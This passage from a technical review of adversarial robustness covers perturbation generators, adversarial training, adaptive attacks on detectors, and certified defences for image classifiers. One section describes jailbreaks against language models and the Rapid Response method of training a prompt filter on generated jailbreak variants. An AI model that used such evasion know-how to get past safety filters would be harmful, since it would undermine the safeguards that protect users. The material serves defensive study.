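A generator that only has to fool the classifier has no reason to vary its output. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, show this for the perturbations of a single image. For any distribution p over the perturbations r within the budget,

E_p[L(x + r, y)] ≤ max L(x + r, y)

The average loss can't exceed the largest loss, so the best distribution always returns the most damaging perturbation (or chooses among several that tie). To prevent this, Dong and colleagues add a reward for entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. The diversity loss in NAG serves the same purpose.

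*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) reports a case of collapse. Its networks take an image and return an altered version that the classifier should assign to a chosen class. The loss penalises the size of the change and rewards alterations that make the classifier rank the chosen class first and keep the other classes in their original order. It does not reward variety.

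One design added approximately the same perturbation in the same place on every image. When the target was "soccer ball", a faint piece of a ball appeared in the corner of each image. The network had in effect learned one universal perturbation, but it didn't work on every image.

Baluja and Fischer nevertheless claim exceptional diversity, mainly because of a second design that redraws the whole image. Their evidence is a page of pictures from several architectures and four target classes, so it doesn't show how much the changes made by a single trained network vary. These networks also have no random input, so each one returns only one altered version of a given image.

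For NAG, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues varied the weight on the diversity loss when attacking ResNet-50. They measured diversity by counting how many labels made up 95% of the classifier's predictions:

| Weight on the diversity loss | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Part of the rise may come from failed attacks. When a perturbation fails, the image keeps its original label, and the original labels cover all 1,000 classes. At the highest weight, 24% of the images kept their labels, compared with 11% at the lowest.

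### Diffusion models and other recent generators

In most recent attacks that use diffusion models, the model mainly keeps the result looking like a plausible image and does not learn a distribution of perturbations. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the images these models generate are not adversarial by themselves. Attackers usually make them adversarial by mixing in the results of another attack, such as PGD, or by steering the model with a classifier's gradients.

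*TRAIL* (2025) adapts the diffusion model's weights to each target image and uses the classifier's gradients at every denoising step. In *TAIGen* (2025), Roy, Jain and colleagues leave the model unchanged and inject perturbations during part of the process, which takes only 3 to 20 steps. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means a typical change of at most about 8 levels per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. *AdvAD* (Adversarial Attacks in Diffusion, 2025) borrows the step-by-step diffusion procedure but uses no trained generative model and is guided only by the attacked classifier.

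*The Power of Many* (2025) trains a generator against a classifier whose weights are randomly reset at the start of every epoch, so the generator can't rely on the quirks of one network. But the trained generator is a fixed transformation that makes one perturbation per image, like Baluja and Fischer's generators.

Collapse remains a general problem for generative models. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) increases the variety of generated images by nudging the generation process along the leading singular directions of the generator's Jacobian. Khrulkov and Oseledets applied the same mathematics to a classifier to find universal perturbations. JIVE's method might also increase the variety of generated perturbations, but its experiments concern ordinary image generation.

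### What counts as a new perturbation?

A generated perturbation could be new because its pixel values differ from those of known ones, because it leads to different labels, or because it uses a direction outside the span of the known ones (the space of all their weighted sums). These papers measured only pixels and labels:

| Source | Kind of novelty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | Pixels | Distance from the learned set to unseen alterations |
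| Dong and colleagues | Pixels | Average ℓ2 distance between samples of 1.95, against 1.56 for PGD restarts |
| Beerens and colleagues | Labels | Nearly the same mistakes as the stored attacks |
| Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues | Labels | 257 labels cover 95% of VGG-F's predictions, against 173 for the 2016 algorithm |
| Mopuri, Uppala and Babu | Labels | 212 labels on the same measure |
| Baluja and Fischer | Appearance | Pictures only |

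It is easy to generate perturbations that differ in their pixels but exploit the same weakness. On a linear classifier, such perturbations can be nearly at right angles to one another because they differ in components that don't affect the classifier's output. The entropy reward used by Dong and colleagues encourages this kind of variation, so it may explain part of their larger distances.

People can also see similarities between perturbations that pixel distances don't capture. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues say that repeated runs of the 2016 algorithm give "very close" perturbations, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found them nearly at right angles to each other.

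Labels are a more relevant measure, but the published counts combine the predictions for ten perturbations. Ten copies of one perturbation that scatters images over 257 labels would get the same score as ten different perturbations that each favour a few labels, so the count can't rule out collapse. A more informative measure would be how often two generated perturbations give the same image different labels. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues show one photograph for which four perturbations produced four different labels.

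Testing for directions outside the span also requires care, because random noise would pass a simple test. An ImageNet-sized image has about 150,000 values, so the projection of a typical random vector onto the span of 100 known perturbations has only about 2.6% of the vector's length. A stricter test would remove the part of the new perturbation that lies within the span, scale the remainder up to the maximum allowed size, and check whether it still fools the classifier. If the classifier were linear and its weight vector lay within the span, the remainder would not change its output.

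Even this test could count a shifted copy of a universal perturbation as new. For a defender, it matters more whether a classifier trained on the old perturbations still fails on the new ones.

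## What does a defender gain by training on known adversarial examples?

Training a classifier on known adversarial examples with their correct labels usually makes it better at resisting those examples and others like them. It may help much less against an attacker who makes new examples to fool the retrained classifier, and some published tests don't include such an attacker.

### Training on a fixed pool

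In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then trained the network for five more passes through the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten perturbations. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. It fooled the network on 76.2% of the validation images, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

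They then repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations made for the retrained network. This time a fresh perturbation fooled the network on 80.0% of the images, slightly more than after the first round. Further rounds never brought the rate below 76.2%.

Training on a fixed pool of adversarial examples fails because others remain outside the pool and because training changes the classifier. Suppose a linear classifier sums 100 pixel values, each averaging a in the positive class and −a in the negative class. A typical positive image scores 100a. The known perturbations all lower each of the first ten values by slightly more than 10a, which makes the score negative.

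Training on these perturbations can teach the classifier to ignore the ten values, so that none of the known perturbations works. But the classifier is then easier to attack through the other values, because a typical positive image now scores only 90a and an attacker can succeed by lowering ten of them by slightly more than 9a each.

VGG-F did improve overall, so this example is too pessimistic, but it suggests why a second round might not build on the first. The second round also seems to have used only the ten new perturbations, so the network could have become vulnerable to the old ones again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report how well the original ten worked after retraining, which would have shown how much the network learned from the pool itself.

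The perturbations may also have been too small. Each training image's perturbation was scaled to the smallest size that fooled the classifier, so the altered images lay only just past the decision boundary. A network can classify such images correctly by moving its boundary very slightly.

### A larger and more varied pool

Also in 2016, *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult) tested whether training on a more varied pool of adversarial examples works better. Its hot/cold attack moves an image towards a chosen wrong class and away from its own, so it can produce nine perturbations for an MNIST digit, one for each wrong class, where FGSM produces one. The paper also used perturbations 5% larger than necessary, so that the altered digits lay further past the class boundary.

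They fine-tuned LeNet on these digits and tested it on 70,000 stored adversarial images that they had kept out of training:

| Images used for extra training | Error on stored adversarial images | Error on ordinary test digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.21% | 0.94% |
| One million digits with small random distortions | 48.35% | 0.70% |
| FGSM | 31.06% | 0.79% |
| Hot/cold, five nearest wrong classes | 21.52% | 0.72% |
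| Hot/cold, all nine wrong classes | 21.10% | 0.68% |
| Hot/cold, all nine, 5% larger | 14.85% | 0.67% |

Going from five wrong classes to nine hardly changed the result, but making the perturbations 5% larger removed about 30% of the remaining errors. In another comparison, networks trained only on the adversarial images most similar to the originals had an error rate of 13.9% on the adversarial test, compared with 5% to 8% for networks trained on less similar images. So the distance past the boundary seems to matter at least as much as the number of directions.

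The test favours the hot/cold networks, though. Of the 14 types of adversarial image in the test set, 12 came from versions of the hot/cold attack, including two enlarged versions. The test images also seem to come from attacks on the networks before fine-tuning. Rozsa and colleagues don't report a new attack on the fine-tuned networks, the step that exposed the weakness of VGG-F.

### A new search at every step

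Adversarial training replaces the fixed pool with a search against the current network. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues follow Mądry and colleagues in writing its aim as

min_θ E[ max_{‖r‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E is the average over images x with their labels y. The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum asks for the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. No one can solve this exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between the two parts:

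1. Take a batch of images and run an attack such as PGD against the current weights.
2. Hold the resulting perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
3. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

An image can have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ adversarial examples, but a defender can train on just the perturbation with the highest loss within the budget, since that loss is an upper limit for all the others. If it is below ln 2, the network classifies the image correctly under every allowed perturbation, including those that nobody has computed. A low loss on ten chosen perturbations doesn't guarantee a low loss on an eleventh.

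This argument depends on finding the true maximum, but PGD finds only a local one. PGD runs from different starting points reach distinct maxima with nearly equal loss, so any one of them is almost as useful for training as the best of them. All the runs could still miss a higher but very narrow peak.

If two perturbations of an image tie for the highest loss, a change in the weights that lowers the loss for one can raise it for the other, which raises the maximum. A defender training on a fixed pool that contains only one of the two would never see this increase. Adversarial training attacks the same image again on a later pass and may then find the other perturbation.

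### When the network weakens the attack

Generating new adversarial examples during training doesn't help much if the attack is weak. PGD needs many gradient computations per image, so researchers first trained ImageNet networks with single-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network can reach a low training loss against these attacks in two very different ways. It can become robust to every perturbation within the budget, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that a single step goes in a poor direction.

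They found the second solution in the version of Inception v3 whose gradients had misled their search for orthogonal directions. On an ordinary Inception v3, a single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack, but on the adversarially trained version it achieved only 7%. (They write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but the comparison makes sense only if 19% is the share achieved.) The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger than on the ordinary network, so the loss had not become flat.

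Attacks computed on other networks revealed the problem. At a budget of 16/256, the single-step attack caused an error rate of 36.3% on the adversarially trained network when computed on a different network, Inception v4, but only 26.6% when computed on the trained network itself. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the network, can always copy the attack of a black-box attacker, who doesn't. A white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is therefore broken, and a poor measure of how robust the network is.

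Training also made the perturbations computed from the network less harmful to other networks. They caused an error rate of 36.4% on the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 43.8% for perturbations from Inception v4.

### Borrowing perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, Ensemble Adversarial Training, was to add adversarial examples made for other, already trained networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken these examples, because they don't depend on its weights, but they can still fool it because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

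The defense is meant for black-box attackers, who compute perturbations on another network and can't interact with the target. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a network robust to the attacks used in training has limited error on a future black-box attack if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the training attacks, a condition the defender can't check in advance.

Their trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, in which the other competitors had to attack the network without access to it. Its developers then released the network, so later attackers could use its gradients.

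Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, trained only on transferred attacks. They assume the attacker can compute perturbations on any public model for the same task but can't see the target's weights, train a new model, or send the target a long series of queries. They consider this the easiest kind of attack to carry out and expect other security measures to handle other kinds of attack.

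PubDef divides public models into four groups by how they were trained: ordinary training, ℓ∞ adversarial training, ℓ2 adversarial training, and training to resist corruptions such as blur. It uses one model from each group, except on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where it leaves out the ℓ2 group because few such models are public. It runs PGD on these models once, before training, and stores the results. For 50 passes through the data, this takes about half as long as adversarial training.

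The test of the defence combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 attacks. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on ordinary images and under the attack that was most successful overall. TRS is a defence that trains several networks together so that their gradients point in different directions.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
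|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 39.1 | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy under the strongest of all 264 was lower than its accuracy on the ones it trained on by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. So here training on a fixed pool did protect against many attacks outside it. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on an ensemble of four public models was weaker than the best attack on a single model, and left PubDef with an accuracy of 91.7%.

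But each of these scores measures a single attack. An attacker who could submit several of the 264 versions of each image would probably succeed more often.

The protection also fails when the attacker can do more than PubDef assumes. With access to the weights, PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. With 1,000 queries per image, the black-box Square attack reduced it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding a separate defence against queries, based on random noise, raised the two accuracies under Square to 79.8% and 78.9% respectively. PubDef therefore removes most of the adversarial examples that attacks on public models lead to, but others remain close to the original image.

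In the VGG-F experiment, the attacker had no such restriction and could compute a new perturbation directly on the retrained network. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

### Do transferred attacks lie in a low-dimensional space?

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalises well because the transferred perturbations of an image lie in a space with few dimensions. If so, a few known perturbations could represent the rest.

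The choice of source models gives some support to this. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about as much. The number of perturbations per model also mattered little. PubDef normally stores four versions of each attacked image, from different random starts, and storing only one lowered accuracy under attack by 0.5 points.

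Leaving out a whole group mattered much more, but only for some groups:

| Source models used on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| All four groups | 88.6% |
| Without the ordinary model | 83.4% |
| Without the ℓ∞ model | 80.6% |
| Without the ℓ2 model | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption-trained model | 56.9% |

Training against a single ℓ2 model gave accuracy above 80% under attacks from the ℓ∞ group, but training against a single ℓ∞ model gave little protection from the ℓ2 group. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that attacks from the ordinary and ℓ∞ groups may in effect be subsets of those from the other two.

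These results are consistent with attacks falling into a few families, each of which the defender can learn from one representative. The direct measurements tested whether the families lie in one small linear space, but these results could hold even if they don't.

Those measurements are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between perturbations of the same image was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group and 0.24 within the ℓ2 group, but only 0.04 within the ordinary group. For three randomly chosen images, Sitawarin and colleagues also found that about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations in each of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups.

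Fifteen should be compared with the maximum possible, 44, rather than with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Each of these groups has four models, so 11 algorithms give 44 perturbations per image, which can't span more than 44 dimensions even if they are unrelated.

The perturbations in the ordinary group could still share some structure despite their low similarity. As in the earlier example of adding 25 perturbations, we would expect a similarity of 0.04 if each had a fifth of its length along one common direction. That common component might explain why the perturbations transfer, in which case PubDef would mainly have to resist that component. One could test this by removing it from each perturbation and checking whether the rest still fools other networks.

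### Training filters for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safety training. Like adversarial examples, jailbreaks come in many variants, so blocking one exact prompt achieves little. They are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they have no perturbation budget.

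Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose detecting new jailbreaks in use and training against them quickly, instead of trying to resist every jailbreak from the start. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect one or a few successful jailbreaks for each known strategy.
2. Have a language model generate variants of each example that aim at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
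3. Use the variants, together with harmless prompts, to update a defence.

The study compared five defences on six jailbreak strategies. The most effective was a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, a language model that screens each prompt before the main model receives it. The main models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the results are averages over the three.

After fine-tuning on a single example of each strategy, the filter reduced the success rate of new attempts at the same strategies by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of modified versions, which it had not trained on, by 93.6%. Another defence, which searches prompts for text patterns, did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the modified ones.

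Most of the benefit came from generating variants of the observed jailbreaks. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but not consistently.

Harmless prompts rarely triggered the filter, partly because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. They also note that the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat, so the filter may be less precise on prompts from elsewhere.

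The 93.6% figure comes from "unseen" attacks that were all modifications of the six strategies in the training data, so it doesn't show how well the filter would handle a new strategy. The attacks also came from test sets built in advance, not from people trying to get past the updated filter. That makes the experiment closer to Rozsa and colleagues' stored images than to the fresh attack on VGG-F. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design new strategies around it.

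Still, the defender can train again after each new attack, so a rapid response doesn't have to anticipate everything. Its value depends on how much damage occurs before the retraining. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. Recognising it then may be good enough when misuse requires a long series of exchanges, but not when a single answer could cause serious harm.

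### What does surviving an attack prove?

A defence that survives the attacks it trained on may only have moved its weak points, so it should be tested against an attacker who knows about it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a static attacker, who uses existing attacks unchanged, from an adaptive one, who designs the attack to defeat the defence.

Warren He and colleagues began with feature squeezing, which makes simplified copies of an image by reducing its colours or smoothing it. If the classifier's outputs for the copies and the original differ too much, the defence rejects the image. Its inventors had reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% against static attacks. He's team designed an attack that took the defence into account, and it succeeded on every image they tried, up to 100 each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

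Even this comparison depends heavily on how well the attack searches for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.945 to beat colour reduction alone, but only 0.601 to beat the combined defence. An image that beats the combined defence must produce nearly the same output with fewer colours, so it will usually beat colour reduction as well. The 0.945 is therefore probably due to a poor search rather than the strength of colour reduction.

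He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately, rejecting an image if any one of them flagged it. To attack all three at once, they treated "adversarial" as an extra class and looked for an image that the classifier would assign to neither the correct class nor the extra one. The average distortion needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still imperceptible.

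One reason is that the detectors had similar weaknesses. Adversarial examples made against either of the two stronger detectors fooled the weakest one more than 90% of the time and the other strong detector about half the time.

But combining detectors could fail even if their errors were independent. Dimitrov and colleagues found boxes of adversarial examples for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the median box contained 10⁴⁸⁶ of them. If three detectors each independently caught 99.9% of the examples in a box that size, 10⁴⁷⁷ would get past all three. The detectors would almost certainly catch an adversarial example chosen at random, but an adaptive attacker uses gradients to search for the ones they miss.

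Newer defences have followed the same pattern. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke representation rerouting, which was then a leading defence for language models, within hours of its release. They add that new defences for image classifiers often fall to existing attacks, once someone tunes them properly.

### How many attacks are enough?

Using many standard attacks is a partial substitute for designing a new one. AutoAttack runs four. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built a much larger set by taking eight well-known attacks apart and recombining their components. They used four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradients, three norms, four optimisers, and two optional steps that an attack can include or leave out. This gives

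4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576

attacks, of which 568 were new. They are not 576 independent tests, since attacks that differ in one component may often reach the same adversarial examples.

Sheatsley and colleagues compared each of 576 attacks with a hypothetical attack that always matches the best result any of them achieved at a given budget. They did this for seven datasets, for networks with and without adversarial training, and for threat models that also count the computation an attack uses. The ranking of the attacks depended strongly on all three. Even the usefulness of a single component, such as an optimiser, depended on the other components in the attack. A defence that survives the best attack on one dataset may therefore fail against a mediocre attack on another dataset.

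Varying the starting points can also make a familiar attack stronger. PGD's random starting points add little variety because random changes to an image hardly alter the network's output. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) chose a random direction in the space of output scores and took two gradient steps to push the scores that way before running PGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, this made the outputs at the starting points about 15 times as far apart.

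With the same amount of computation, the measured accuracy of that network fell from 46.06% to 44.45%. The network was the same in both tests, so the first figure had overstated its robustness by at least 1.6 percentage points. Any accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because further attacks can only lower it.

The size of the drop in accuracy is informative, though. A longer run by Tashiro and colleagues, with 3,000 gradient steps per image, reduced the accuracy to 44.00%. A different attack had already reduced it to 44.03% with 180,000 steps. Such close agreement between very different searches gives some reason to think that few adversarial examples remain to be found for the images still classified correctly. PubDef's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 88.6% to zero once the attacker could use its gradients.

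## Can the vulnerability be removed without finding every adversarial example?

A defender can't go through every adversarial example one by one, because a single region around one CIFAR-10 image can contain more than 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. But one change to a network can remove them all at once, so their number doesn't make removal impossible. How many remain after the best current defences is a separate question.

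A defender has two main options that don't require finding every adversarial example. One is to suppress the input directions that many perturbations share. The other is to build a network whose answer provably stays the same under any perturbation within the budget.

### The directions a network relies on

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions that change a network's answer on nearly every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that decision boundaries curve most strongly in a limited set of shared directions. Jetley and colleagues computed such directions separately for each class c:

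1. Take images that the network assigns to other classes, and use DeepFool to move each one to the boundary with class c.
2. At each boundary point, compute the second derivatives of the gap between the score of c and the score of the image's original class. They describe how the gap curves in every direction.
3. Average these matrices over all the images and find the eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue gives the average curvature along it.

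They then moved images along these directions. More and more images entered class c as they moved along the most positively curved directions, whether forwards or backwards. Images of class c left it when moved along the most negatively curved ones. Moving images along flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range. On one CIFAR-10 network, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same stripes worked on most other images.

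The rest of the image hardly affected the result. If t is an image's component along one of these directions and x⊥ is everything at right angles to it, the score of class c was approximately

f_c(x) ≈ G(t) + H(x⊥)

Moving the image by s along the direction therefore changes the score by G(t + s) − G(t), whatever x⊥ is. This would explain why universal perturbations exist and why they push most images into a few dominant classes.

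Jetley and colleagues next tested whether the networks need these directions to classify ordinary images. They kept a chosen number of directions per class, removed everything else from each image, and measured accuracy. In many cases, keeping a relatively small number of highly curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while keeping the same number of flat directions was nearly useless. Perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and the universal algorithm lay mostly in the same highly curved directions.

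The singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations gave the same pattern. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to a subspace, it needed only small perturbations if the objects in the images were still recognisable there, and large ones if they weren't.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a few shared directions can be enough to attack most images. Scale the gradient at each image to length 1, and let s be the average share of its squared length that lies within k chosen directions. For any α below √s, the gradient's component within those directions is shorter than α on at most

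(1 − s)/(1 − α²)

of the images. If s is 0.9, the component is at least 0.5 on 87% of the images. With flat boundaries, an attacker who can use only those k directions would need at most twice the usual budget on these images.

Removing the k directions would leave about a third of the gradient's length (√0.1). If the network's scores stayed the same, an attacker would then need a perturbation about three times as large as usual. But removal would also change the scores, because it deletes the part of each image that lies in those directions.

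### What suppression costs

To measure the trade-off, Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet images and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. This discards fine detail. They had computed DeepFool perturbations for the original network, without the resizing, and they also tested longer versions of them on 2,000 images:

| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | Twice as long | Three times | Ten times |
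|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 66.20% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

The mildest resizing seems to block two thirds of the attacks while lowering accuracy by two points. But DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so its perturbations fail if they lose even a little of their effect. Even at ten times their original length, they were only about 2.4% as long as the average image.

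The fooling rate at the original length rises as the images lose more detail, probably because blurring alone changes some labels. Some of the 41.65% is therefore not due to the attack.

A flat boundary would produce a similar recovery as the perturbation was lengthened. At 100 pixels, the average perturbation kept 59% of its length. If it pointed along the gradient and the resizing acted like a projection, it would keep 0.59², or 35%, of its effect, so it would have to be about 2.8 times as long to regain its original effect. In the experiment, tripling the length brought the fooling rate to 60%.

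Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy, because networks use them to classify. They also argue that the network remains just as vulnerable along the directions it still uses. When they confined DeepFool to the directions that remain after the resizing, the attack was as effective as before.

However, suppressing non-robust features can make a classifier less vulnerable, even if it lowers accuracy. In the earlier example of a classifier with one robust and one non-robust feature, using both features gives an accuracy of 98.7%, and a typical image is 0.0125 from the boundary. Removing the non-robust feature lowers accuracy to 84% but increases that distance to 1, so the attacker needs a perturbation 80 times as long.

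### Networks trained to be robust

Jetley and colleagues tested only ordinary networks. Adversarial training changes how the network responds to directions in the input instead of deleting them, so it could in principle avoid the loss of accuracy.

In practice, robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images, on average, than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 8.5 points on ImageNet for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

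These figures may understate the loss in accuracy, because about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group had extra training data and the ordinary ImageNet networks used an older training recipe. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

So Jetley and colleagues' conclusion about accuracy has held up, but robust training provides a lot of protection relative to the accuracy lost. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while an ordinary network classifies almost none correctly under the same attack.

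That network also shows that some suppression can be nearly free. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from networks that had already had adversarial training. They froze the weights and changed each value a that enters an activation function as follows:

- If a is within T of its channel's average μ, replace it with μ.
- Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

Here T is a multiple of the channel's standard deviation. Amini and colleagues chose the multiple that gave the best robustness without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. They reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still exploit them. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

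MeanSparse doesn't directly test Jetley and colleagues' claim, because it suppresses small changes in internal features rather than whole directions in the input. Some of the gain may also come from the operation making attacks less effective. Its gradient is zero wherever it returns μ, and in Kim and colleagues' tests, rounding pixel values, which also removes gradients, had badly impaired gradient attacks. AutoAttack's Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so it is a partial check. The operation is also vulnerable at the edge of the band around μ, where a tiny change in its input can make its output jump by T.

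### Proving that no perturbation works

A network that withstands AutoAttack may still have adversarial examples. For a two-class linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary provides a proof of robustness, because no shorter perturbation can change the answer. Certified robustness extends this idea to neural networks.

One method limits how fast the network's scores can change. A score f has Lipschitz constant K if, for every input x and perturbation r,

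|f(x + r) − f(x)| ≤ K‖r‖₂

With two classes, the sign of f(x) determines the predicted class, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change it. For example, if f(x) is 2 and K is 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.5. With more classes, we compute a radius for the predicted class against each of the others and take the smallest.

It is difficult to find a small enough K. We can multiply the constants of the layers, but the product may be far too large. Twenty layers that can each stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.5 give a bound of about 3,300, even if no perturbation is stretched that much in every layer.

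Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network from operations that never increase distances. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a perturbation without changing its length. Its non-linearity takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The network combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one position instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

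Most older networks of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to two billion, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising with size.

Other methods compute bounds for one image at a time. They work out the range of values in each layer to prove that the true class always has the highest score. Dimitrov and colleagues also computed such ranges, but to prove that every point in a box is adversarial. If the inputs to a linear layer Wx + b lie within ρ of their central values c, the outputs lie within |W|ρ of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

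Simple ranges can be too wide because they don't account for how values depend on one another. If two neurons both copy the same input between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −2 to 2. More precise verifiers track these relationships but need more computation.

### Randomised smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe deterministic certification as exact but hard to scale to large models. Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It adds many samples of random noise to an image, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If each pixel value receives independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has probability p greater than 1/2, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

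R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and the network gives the same answer for 90% of noisy copies, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If it gives that answer for 99%, R is 1.16.

The formula works for any classifier because noise smooths out abrupt changes. Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. It is zero when p is 1/2, so p can't fall to 1/2 within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary, for which the formula gives the exact distance.

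This radius assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, gives the more general form

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common classes. In the example with 90%, a runner-up with a probability of only 2% would raise the radius from 0.64 to 0.83.

In practice, one has to estimate p from samples. Sun and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, p is only known to be at least about 0.9993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. Certifying one image took an average of 14 seconds on a single graphics card.

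Smoothing also requires the network to recognise very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of σ has a typical length of 55σ, while a p of 90% certifies a radius of only 1.28σ. The network must therefore classify images correctly under noise about 43 times as long as the largest perturbation it is certified against. On ImageNet the ratio is about 300.

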